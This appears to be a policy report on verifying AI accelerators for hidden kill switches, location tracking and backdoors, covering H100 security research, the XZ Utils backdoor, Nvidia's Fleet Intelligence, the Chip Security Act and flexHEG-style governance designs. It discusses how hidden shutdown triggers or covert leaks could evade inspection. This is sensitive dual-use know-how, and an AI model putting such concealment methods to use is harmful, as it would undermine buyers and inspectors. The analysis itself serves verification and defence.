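The 2025 study of the H100 by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University shows how much skilled outsiders can learn without the vendor's source code. They added monitoring code to Nvidia's open driver, intercepted its messages to the GPU and matched them with 1,588 command types from Nvidia's development kit. For the closed parts, they relied on patents, a conference talk and an Nvidia engineer's answer on a public forum.

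These sources were not always consistent. For example, the talk and the patents assigned attestation to different controllers. The team thought the job had probably moved from one to the other as the design developed, and noted that this didn't matter for their purposes because they trusted both. However, someone searching for a hidden function would want to know which controller performs attestation.

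The researchers also tried to read the GPU's control registers, small memory cells that hold settings and status information. Their program checked about 4.2 million positions from the server. With confidential computing switched on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, which could mean that nothing was there or that the GPU was hiding it. Another 1,042 positions still returned values, and the team asked Nvidia to explain why. The team could not tell what most registers did.

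They then examined six routes by which data travels between the server and the GPU, and found several weaknesses that a dishonest data-centre operator might use:

- The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GSP but not the information around them. An operator could follow the GPU's activity and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop commands.
- The signal confirming that the GPU had wiped its memory was unprotected, so an operator could tamper with it.
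- The time a transfer took gave away something about its size.

Gu and colleagues could only make an informed guess about the route that matters most to customers, the one CUDA uses to send programs and data. The CUDA libraries are closed, and most of what they do isn't visible from the kernel driver. The team marked the route's security as unknown and reported their findings to Nvidia.

The open driver made most of this study possible, which is a good argument for publishing even part of the code. But the team was testing whether the H100 protects a customer from the data centre's owner, and assumed that Nvidia was honest. Google made a similar assumption about AMD and Intel. None of these teams was looking for functions that the vendor had hidden on purpose, so a buyer can't take their silence to mean that they searched and found none.

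### Does anyone inspect open code?

Supporters of open source often argue that when anyone can read a program's code, somebody will notice a backdoor. The best recent test of this claim is XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools that most versions of Linux include.

An unknown person or group calling itself Jia Tan began contributing to XZ in 2021. XZ's only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was an unpaid volunteer. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan did useful work for two years and gained the right to publish new versions.

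In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of the XZ library with a backdoor. The program that handles remote logins on some Linux systems loads this library, so the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those machines without a password. Jia Tan had hidden the malicious program in files that looked like damaged test data. The instruction that started unpacking it was in the packages released for distribution but not in the public repository, where most reviewers would have read the code. Rebuilding from the released package would have reproduced the backdoor, so a reproducible build would have exposed it only if someone had also built the repository's version and compared the two.

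Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was measuring a database's performance when he noticed that failed logins were using too much processor time. A login attempt took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but not the stable versions that most servers run.

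Sceptics conclude that openness failed, because no reviewer spotted the backdoor by reading the code and the open project gave a stranger the access needed to plant it. They add that Freund might never have looked if Jia Tan's backdoor had run faster. Defenders reply that Freund could investigate a half-second delay in someone else's software because the source was public, and that specialists around the world worked out most of the attack within days.

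Both have a point, but the case is less encouraging for accelerators than the defenders suggest. Freund could watch the backdoor at work by running diagnostic tools on his own computer, which the owner of a Blackwell GPU can't do with the GSP firmware. A vendor also wouldn't need to spend two years winning a maintainer's trust, because it already writes and signs all the code.

XZ was an unglamorous program maintained by one tired volunteer, though, and other open code gets far more attention. Four large companies and hired reviewers check Caliptra, and people also try out new tools on it. *Mjolnir* uses AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in the firmware and circuits of roots of trust. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells software for checking chip designs, claims to have found 10 critical problems and more than 50 other high-priority ones in Caliptra's 300,000 lines of design code.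 Caspia has an interest in reporting a high number, and it gave details of only one type of problem, which involved deliberate electrical disturbances. But because the code is public, Caliptra's developers and Caspia's competitors can check the claim once the details are published.

If Nvidia published the source code of its GSP firmware, more people would surely read it than read XZ's. Chinese government laboratories would have strong reasons to search it for an off-switch and to announce any they found.

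## What have buyers of American AI chips been offered, and how have they responded?

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of its H20 chip and asked for supporting documents. The CAC's statement, quoted in TRT World (2025), claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia has mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It did not name the experts or specify which documents would be enough.

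The CAC also pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, had proposed this in the Chip Security Act in May 2025.

An Nvidia spokesperson responded that the chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Nvidia made the same case at greater length in its essay on backdoors and kill switches.

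Nvidia has since given customers a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, which includes a program with public source code that they can examine. The tool can also show where chips are, and in November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use it.

### Why China turned chips away

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within American export limits, but Washington blocked its sale to China in April 2025. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. The Trump administration let sales resume in July, and the CAC summoned Nvidia about two weeks later.

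In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips.

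The August notices fit a security worry, because they were strictest where spying or a shutdown would do the most harm. The later measures look more like support for Chinese chipmakers. According to the Financial Times, officials had compared Chinese chips with the Nvidia models available in China and concluded that the Chinese ones were about as good. An audit that cleared Nvidia's chips would not have changed that comparison. Pride may also have played a part. The newspaper reported that Chinese leaders felt insulted by remarks from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had said in July that America wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to its technology.

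Because a refusal can have so many motives, it is weak evidence of distrust. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the Chinese government seriously suspects Nvidia's chips. Suppose also that a suspicious government would discourage purchases 90 per cent of the time, and one that only wanted to help its own industry would do so 70 per cent of the time (both figures are invented). The refusal would then raise the observer's estimate to only about 56 per cent.

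Chinese companies seem to have been keener on American chips than their regulator was. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Suppliers probably sought permission for so many chips because they expected customers to want them. But none of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

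Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad. They lease about 65 per cent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Others buy smuggled chips. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for the act, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

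These customers were evidently willing to buy without an audit. But a company training a commercial chatbot may accept a small risk of espionage or shutdown to get faster chips, so its choice is a poor guide to what the Chinese army or a ministry would accept.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and made it generally available, free of charge, in May 2026. Data-centre operators can use it to find GPUs that are idle, overheating or starting to fail. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describe the main steps:

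1. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers.
2. The agent reads telemetry, which means measurements such as each GPU's temperature, power use and workload. It also checks that all the servers have the same software versions and settings.
3. The agent sends these readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The customer can look at them there for all its sites together, for one site or for a single server.
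4. On Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin generation, attestation confirms that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. The tool also works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without this check.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia could estimate which country a chip was in from the time the chip took to communicate with the company's servers, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

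For example, if a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, the formula in the first section puts the chip at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so even a perfectly straight cable to Shenzhen would need 26 milliseconds for the round trip.

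A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to respond might be in Shenzhen or on a congested network in Johor. The method is therefore better at clearing an honest customer with a good connection than at proving that a chip was smuggled.

More precise estimates need more servers. The CAIS Action Fund expects the method to locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). A single server could prove that only if the reply arrived within about half a millisecond, so every data centre would need a trusted server nearby.

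Unless the chip itself signs the reply, its owner could have a different machine answer. The tool lacks attestation on Hopper GPUs, which presumably weakens location checks too.

### What the public code leaves out

In 2025 Nvidia promised that customers would be able to read the agent's source code. By May 2026 it was saying that Fleet Intelligence was available as an open-source project (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia also calls Fleet Intelligence fully auditable, as Jacobs reports, and says the platform can't disable GPUs or change how they behave.

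A buyer's own engineers could check much of this for the agent. They could read the code, compile it themselves, look for any instruction that changes a GPU's settings, and compare the data the agent sends with the list of data it is supposed to collect. This is the easier kind of inspection described in the first section, because the agent is a small component with a declared purpose.

The rest of the system is harder to check.

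| Part | What a buyer can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The source code and the data it sends | Little, if the buyer compiles it |
| GPU firmware | Whether its readings look plausible | Any function that the agent never uses |
| Attestation | Whether the signature is valid | Whether the chip reports honestly |
| Nvidia's cloud service | What appears on the customer's screen | Who else can see the data, and what they do with it |

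An off-switch would most likely be in the GPU's firmware, which remains closed. Whoever designed the switch would have no reason to mention it in the monitoring agent, whose code customers can read. That code can therefore support Nvidia's claim that Fleet Intelligence is not a kill switch, but it doesn't help answer the CAC's original question, which was about the chip.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. Customers can't confirm this by reading the agent's code. Even if Nvidia published the code of its cloud service, they couldn't check whether Nvidia's servers were running that version.

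Even the data that the monitoring agent openly sends may be sensitive. The CAIS Action Fund argues that reporting a chip's location is less intrusive than the monitoring Nvidia already promotes, and mentions that power readings could reveal when a company is training an AI model. This is a fair reply to people who object only to location checks, but to a foreign defence ministry it sounds like a reason to refuse the monitoring as well. Inspecting the code wouldn't address this concern, because the agent already discloses that it sends the data.

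### From option to condition

When Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence, Jacobs thought it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Within a year, Nvidia required some customers to use it.

On 6 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, so the companies had a strong reason to join. Nvidia had not made clear whether existing partners would have to join too. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had also told cloud providers to keep at least 51 per cent of their computing services for customers outside China.

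On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, the tool will help verify the identity and location of chips during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the hardware is still there. It had not announced any penalties for refusing, and TecnoAndroid adds that it had not given a timetable or the exact method for checking locations.

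Nvidia was under political pressure at the time. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, over suspected smuggling to China, and Congress was about to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

Under this report's definitions, Fleet Intelligence does not quite turn a GPU into a governed chip, because the function is in separate software and the vendor imposed the requirement. The difference is small for a neocloud that has to install it, because the company must still run a program that reports on its chips, and the US government can benefit from the results.

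The episode also supports the worry that an inspection can become outdated. In May 2026 a careful buyer could have read the agent's code, found nothing wrong and installed it as a convenience. By December running the program was a condition of doing business for some customers. The buyer could not have learned this from any code review, because the requirement could be imposed without changing the code.

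### Buyers outside China

American licensing rules give many buyers little room to bargain. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some companies with American ties. Exports to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the parties are on an approved list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A worldwide licence requirement also covers data centres that provide more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies.

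Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has a regional office in Malaysia. He told Martin that he supported the aim of stopping smugglers but worried about "vilifying an entire region". He said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and that his company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped them get approval.

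The American reseller's reasoning probably applies widely, though one reseller can't speak for Malaysian companies or governments. A buyer who needs the US government's permission and a place in Nvidia's queue has strong reasons to accept the tool and is in a weak position to ask for the firmware's source code in return.

Singapore's government has been more concerned about smuggling than about hidden functions, at least in public. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his country does not enforce American export controls but doesn't want companies to use it to evade them. Singaporean and American officials had inspected Megaspeed's premises together the year before.

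Nvidia names Yotta in India, Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison in Indonesia and YTL in Malaysia among the cloud companies that use its chips, and promotes regional clouds to governments that want more control over their data. A domestic data centre protects a government from a foreign cloud company and from some foreign courts, but not from a function inside the chip. The cloud companies' continued business with Nvidia therefore shows that they consider the chips worth having, and perhaps that they have few alternatives.

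TecnoAndroid raises practical questions about how the verification will work for European cloud companies. Privacy law could complicate it, though the location of a GPU in a data centre will rarely count as personal data. The sponsors' June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to explain how the rules apply in countries with data privacy laws or laws that keep data within the country.

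### The Chip Security Act

At the start of December 2026, the Chip Security Act was still a bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate's version of the defence bill included it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but President Trump had not endorsed it. Lawmakers were circulating revised wording, and House leaders of both parties supported adding some chip restrictions to the final bill.

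On 3 December Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*.

The June text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. It could be a location check like the one described above, repeated visits to the buyer's site, or regular statements by an American company that controls the chips. The department could record each exported chip's location and user. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States.

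The June text of the bill states that nothing in the section directs the commerce secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop or limit a chip outside a permitted area.) This is weaker than the CAIS Action Fund's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The text doesn't clearly prohibit the secretary from requiring a kill switch under another law, and it doesn't prohibit a vendor from building one voluntarily. Another clause preserves the secretary's other powers to enforce export controls.

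Critics had a stronger case against the original Senate bill, which required officials to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that this would in effect lead manufacturers to install a kill switch, which hostile hackers might learn to use against American hospitals or infrastructure. The June text no longer includes the phrase, and it requires the department to consider whether any later, stronger mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities and to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

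These are sensible protections, but the buyer would have to trust the Commerce Department to apply them. The department would consult experts in firmware and hardware security while developing the rules. The bill's requirements for the mechanisms include neither an independent inspection of the chip for the buyer nor a right for the buyer to read the mechanism's code.

The bill provides for inspections of the buyer. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the March version called for "periodic" visits, when only random or short-notice ones would stop a smuggler from preparing. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. American prosecutors have alleged that smugglers used dummy servers to fool inspectors after sending the real ones to China. A buyer checking for hidden functions needs unpredictable samples for the same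 reason, but the bill does not provide for them.

### Foster's plan for licensed chips

The bill would help American officials find a diverted chip but would not let them turn it off. Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview summarised by Infobae, that he plans to introduce a stricter proposal in 2027. Under it, advanced processors would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before coming online.

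Foster's proposal would legally require the licence check described in the first section, which works even on a disconnected chip but is so far only a theoretical design. The Chip Security Act's sponsors, including Foster, have promised not to require this kind of mechanism in the present bill, but that promise does not stop a later Congress from requiring one.

Foster's chances may improve in January, when his party takes control of both houses of Congress. Whether the industry could comply is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called even the present bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet those requirements, but they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Location checks are also much simpler than a secure licensing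 system.

A foreign buyer has reason to take the plan seriously before it becomes law. Accelerators often stay in service for several years, and Petrie and Aarne thought firmware might be able to add a licence check to existing chips. Someone who buys American accelerators in 2026 might therefore receive the check in a later update. The buyer could refuse the update, provided the chip kept working without it.

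## Could a governed chip be built so that rival states can inspect it?

Vendors design accelerators for speed rather than ease of inspection. Some researchers propose designing the control function so that governments that distrust each other could all check it.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan, called flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They propose putting each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small extra computer, the guarantee processor, which would monitor the accelerator and sign statements about its activity. A state could use these statements to show a rival that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the model or the exact figure. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as a licence requirement.

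Nobody seems to have built a complete version. Ansari judges that this kind of on-chip metering still needs research, and the prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention relies on measurements of power use.

### What the interlock does

A guarantee processor that only received reports from the accelerator would have to believe them. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer to put a component called an interlock on the accelerator's only connection to the outside. It would work roughly like this:

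1. Data and instructions arrive at the interlock, where the guarantee processor can read them.
2. The guarantee processor checks the work against its rules and can refuse to pass it on.
3. The accelerator does the calculation, and the guarantee processor repeats a small random part to check the answer.
4. The interlock encrypts the results so that only approved recipients can read them.

Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, enough to repeat roughly half a per cent of that chip's work.

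A separate governance processor can be much simpler than an accelerator and need not contain trade secrets, so its designers could publish the full design. Outsiders could then read it and compare it with randomly chosen chips. Spreading the governance controls throughout the accelerator would make them harder to remove, but Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it would also make outside audits harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that there is little precedent for a fast processor trusted by all rival parties, though a governance processor could be much slower than the AI chip.

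According to Petrie and Aarne, the interlock allows robust verification "without requiring trust in the accelerator's internal operation". If they are right, a vendor could keep its accelerator design secret and inspectors could focus on the small open part.

But the interlock has to keep up with the traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of that would take about 11 per cent of the chip's computing power. Encrypting the 128 gigabytes a second that pass between the chip and its server would take only about 0.5 per cent.

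Petrie and Aarne favour building the interlock into the server's network card, which a third party might be able to replace. But a network card handles traffic between servers, not the commands that a server's own processor sends to the accelerator. The card could compensate by reading the accelerator's memory directly, though they concede that a sophisticated attacker might falsify those readings.

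### Would the accelerator's internals still matter?

Petrie and Aarne mainly want to stop owners from lying about how they use their accelerators, whereas a buyer worries about what the vendor can do. The table assumes an interlock that covers every connection and works as claimed.

| Feared function | What the interlock could do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | Block messages to unapproved recipients | A few bytes hidden in ordinary results |
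| Remote disabling | Block commands that arrive openly | A trigger hidden in ordinary data, or a timer in the accelerator |
| Licence check | Run the declared check in open firmware | A second check in the accelerator's closed firmware |
| Covert copying | Encrypt all results for approved recipients | Small secrets hidden in results that users receive |

The interlock is most useful against copying. A vendor would struggle to get a whole AI model past it, but might be able to hide a 32-byte encryption key in tiny variations in the accelerator's normal output.

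The interlock is much weaker against a shutdown. If the accelerator is built to halt when a particular 64-bit number appears in its data, the interlock can't filter out that number unless someone has identified it. A timer could also stop the accelerator after 20,000 hours without any message. The interlock can block the accelerator's communications but can't keep it running, so a buyer who fears a shutdown would still need someone to inspect the accelerator's firmware and circuits.

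FlexHEG would also add new ways to stop the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the accelerator unless it receives an update every three months or so. In some versions, if anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would destroy the accelerator, for example with a surge from charged capacitors or by igniting a reactive material on the chip.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct mechanism completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This is sensible, but a buyer could confirm the separation only by destroying some of the enclosures. Ansari argues instead for tamper-evident seals, like those used in nuclear inspections, which show whether someone has opened the device. These should suit buyers better because they put no explosive or fuse next to the chips, although someone has to inspect the seals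 in person.

### Two blocs, two processors

Publishing a chip's design does not remove all suspicion that it contains a deliberate flaw. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival states design the guarantee processor together and justify every choice, which would make it harder to hide a subtle weakness.

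If relations are too bad for that, each bloc could build its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs ever differed. Neither bloc could then use its processor to issue a false report. But either could stop the chips by making its processor give a wrong answer, which is what a buyer worried about a kill switch wants to avoid.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a version with three processors that decide by majority vote. This would protect against one hostile processor, but two rival blocs would have to find someone else to make the third.

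States outside either bloc might gain the most. A Malaysian buyer could trust a processor that both American and Chinese engineers had examined, because each government would have a strong motive to expose the other's tricks, unless the buyer thought the two had colluded.

### Thousands of small off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a control that would be much harder to remove. It consists of thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, scattered through the accelerator. Each controls an essential function, such as addition or data routing.

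When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero and stops its part of the chip from working. Each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The licence adds to the block's allowance, which then runs down with use, as in the licence check described earlier.

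Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the number in an H100. Someone trying to remove the chip's restrictions would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

This redundancy helps the government that imposes the control, but it makes a hidden one harder for a buyer to rule out. A vendor might need to alter only one block to obey a second, secret key, because a chip that fails in one place can give faulty results everywhere. Inspectors would therefore have to check all 10,000 blocks, which together would be about 60 times the size of Caliptra, the open root of trust, assuming four transistors per gate.

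Petrie also recommends mixing several block designs and placing their circuits next to the chip's essential circuits. That would make the control harder to remove, but it would also give inspectors more designs to study, interspersed with circuits the vendor wants to keep secret.

A control can be hard to remove without being harder to inspect. The main version of Petrie's block stores no secrets, only a public key fixed in its circuits, so the vendor could publish the design without helping attackers much. Once inspectors understood one block, they could use software to compare the copies. But Petrie says that third parties would need to investigate in detail the design, the manufacturing and the way keys are created and installed. Even a block with no hidden functions would accept a foreign government's commands if that government held the private key.

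Another problem is that the chip would have to send out random numbers to get its licences. Petrie estimates that it would send about 10 kilobytes of them, and acknowledges that this may worry the owners of isolated data centres. Encrypted data looks random too, so an inspector watching the traffic couldn't tell whether the chip was sending fresh random numbers or stolen secrets, and 10 kilobytes could hold about 300 encryption keys.

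One of Petrie's alternative designs would largely avoid this. It generates each number from the block's identity and a counter, so an inspector can predict what the chip should send. But every block then needs permanent memory for the counter.

### Sharing the keys

Several parties could share control of a chip, which would carry out an order only if at least m of the n parties had signed it. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the guarantee processor hashes a proposed update and checks each signature against a list of authorised parties. It ignores unknown signers and duplicates, and accepts the update once it has counted enough valid signatures.

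If five governments each hold one key, the effect of the rule depends on whether a chip stops when it receives an order or when it does not receive a licence.

| Signatures required | Governments needed to stop a chip by order | Governments needed to stop it by withholding a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

When m of n governments must sign, any m can issue a shutdown order and any n − m + 1 can block a licence. With five governments, if all must sign a shutdown order, the other four cannot shut down the chips of a buyer whose own government holds a key. But requiring all five to sign each licence lets any one of them stop the buyer's chips by not signing.

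Under Aarne and Petrie's basic plan, every approving state must sign each firmware update, updates expire after perhaps three months, and chips lock if no new one arrives, so one state's refusal could lock the chips. If each of five governments had an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing to sign, an update would fail 41 per cent of the time. If only three of the five had to sign, it would fail less than 1 per cent of the time. But governments do not act independently, and three allies could use the three-of-five rule against the other two. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

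Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller number of states extend the life of the current firmware when they cannot agree on the next version. If a single signature were enough, a government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old firmware in its own data centres. If an extension needed most of the states, a few could again stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Chips could also fall back to a limited mode instead of stopping, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build into early versions.

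None of this would protect a buyer from the accelerator's own firmware if the vendor kept the only signing key for it.

### What nuclear inspectors tried

Arms-control experts have worked for decades on equipment that two rivals must both trust. When an inspector measures a nuclear warhead, the inspector wants to be sure that the instrument gives true readings, while the host wants to be sure that it doesn't reveal the warhead's design. With a governed chip, the government that requires the control is in the inspector's position, and the buyer is in the host's.

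Each side wants to be the last to examine the inspection equipment in private. Under New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days ahead, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). The host had eight hours to examine and partly disassemble it while the inspectors watched. The host also stored the equipment between visits, which gave it opportunities to tamper.

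MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, suggest a way around the problem:

1. Both sides design the instrument together and allow no "black boxes", parts that one side does not fully understand.
2. The host examines several identical copies.
3. The inspectors randomly choose one copy to use and at least one other to take home and dismantle.
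4. Both sides test the chosen instrument at the host's site before using it.

If a host tampered with one of five copies, there would be a one in five chance of that copy being used in the inspection and the same chance of the inspectors taking it home.

The instrument also needs an information barrier, which, like the warhead program in the Underhanded C Contest, displays only an agreed answer. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007. They used radioactive cobalt at first so they could discuss the work freely, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*. The finished device runs on batteries and contains ordinary commercial electronics. It checks whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium is above a threshold. The team tested it on plutonium in Scotland in 2012.

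The two countries also rehearsed inspections. In a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, Britain played a nuclear state and Norway played the inspectors. The hosts, who had orders to put security first, withheld the building's plans, used ambiguous language and would not explain how the warhead container was made. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the inspectors left with an incomplete picture, unsure whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector. If two close allies had this much trouble in a rehearsal, an American chip vendor and a Chinese laboratory would probably have more.

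### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors could check a large order by testing a small sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every thousand, which would give a 63 per cent chance of selecting at least one altered device if 1,000 had been altered. For the nearly 880,000 chips that Washington had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026, inspectors would test about 880. Destroying all 880 would cost about $26 million at the earlier assumed price of $30,000 each, or 0.1 per cent of the order's value.

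The complexity of AI chips is a major obstacle to inspection. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an information barrier that uses analogue circuits, and notes that inspectors cannot yet fully examine modern digital hardware. Arms-control engineers can choose simpler parts because their instrument has only one task, but an AI accelerator needs billions of tiny transistors to be worth buying.

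An instrument for inspecting warheads is used for short periods with both sides present, while an AI accelerator may run for years in its owner's building and receive many updates. Nuclear treaties usually let each side inspect the other, so a host that cheats has to worry about the next visit. A country that only buys chips lacks that leverage over the country that sells them.

MacArthur and colleagues consider only cases in which both sides are committed to their agreement, but a buyer looking for a secret off-switch is worried that the other side is not.

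### Secrets, export rules and cost

The interlock would reduce the conflict over trade secrets, since the vendor could let inspectors examine the guarantee processor and keep the rest secret. But if the buyer also wanted to rule out a timer in the accelerator, the vendor would have to show its most valuable designs to people who might work for a competitor's government.

US law might not allow rival states to inspect such a chip. Export rules generally treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen as an export, even within the United States. The controls on advanced accelerators cover the technology for developing and making them as well as the finished chips. A vendor would therefore probably need a licence before a Chinese inspector could read its design code, and the US government has less reason to approve that than the sale of a finished chip.

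US export controls generally do not cover information that anyone can freely obtain, so foreign inspectors can study published designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra without asking permission. Joint design is harder, since American engineers might need a licence to share unpublished drafts with Chinese colleagues.

The cost looks manageable by comparison. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might normally accept an extra 1 or 2 per cent on the price of a data centre, and 5 per cent to satisfy regulations. They estimate that developing a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million.

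Time is a more serious constraint. Petrie and Aarne think a retrofitted version could be ready in two to four years if everything went smoothly. If vendors built the control into new accelerators, those would take roughly four to eight years to displace older ones at the leading edge of AI.

Few buyers could inspect such a system themselves. Aarne and Petrie note that chip buyers are typically poorly equipped to judge security, and that vendors rush to release products ahead of competitors. Several smaller countries could share an inspection laboratory. Aarne and Petrie also suggest giving outside researchers randomly chosen devices to attack and paying them for the flaws they find.

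### Putting the control outside the chip

If the control is in a separate device, the buyer can examine that device without asking the vendor to open the accelerator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses network taps, which record the data passing between chips, and sensors placed near the chips. It concludes that such devices avoid the worst problems of hardware security.

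External sensors and network taps have drawbacks for the government that wants the information. A sensor is imprecise because it has to infer what a chip is doing from outside. Accurate monitoring might require one device per chip, or millions in total. The strongest network taps would require changes to proprietary networking hardware, some of which shares a package with the AI chip. A tap also needs unencrypted data or the decryption key, so a buyer would have to accept a new risk of spying to get a device that is simpler to audit.

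External devices are better suited to checking location and reporting usage than to enforcing licences, because an owner can disconnect one and keep computing. The government would learn only that the reports had stopped. This weakens the government's control but reassures the buyer, whose accelerator no longer contains a declared off-switch. Inspectors would also have an easier job, because licensing could no longer explain any code they found that stopped the chip.

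On-site visits rely on even less technology, and neither side would need to trust a new chip or key for them. The earlier sampling calculation also applies to missing chips. If 1 per cent of a large order had gone, inspectors who asked to see 299 randomly chosen serial numbers would probably notice. But visits can't show what the accelerators are computing, and a defence ministry may object to foreign inspectors in its data centre even more than to a monitoring device.

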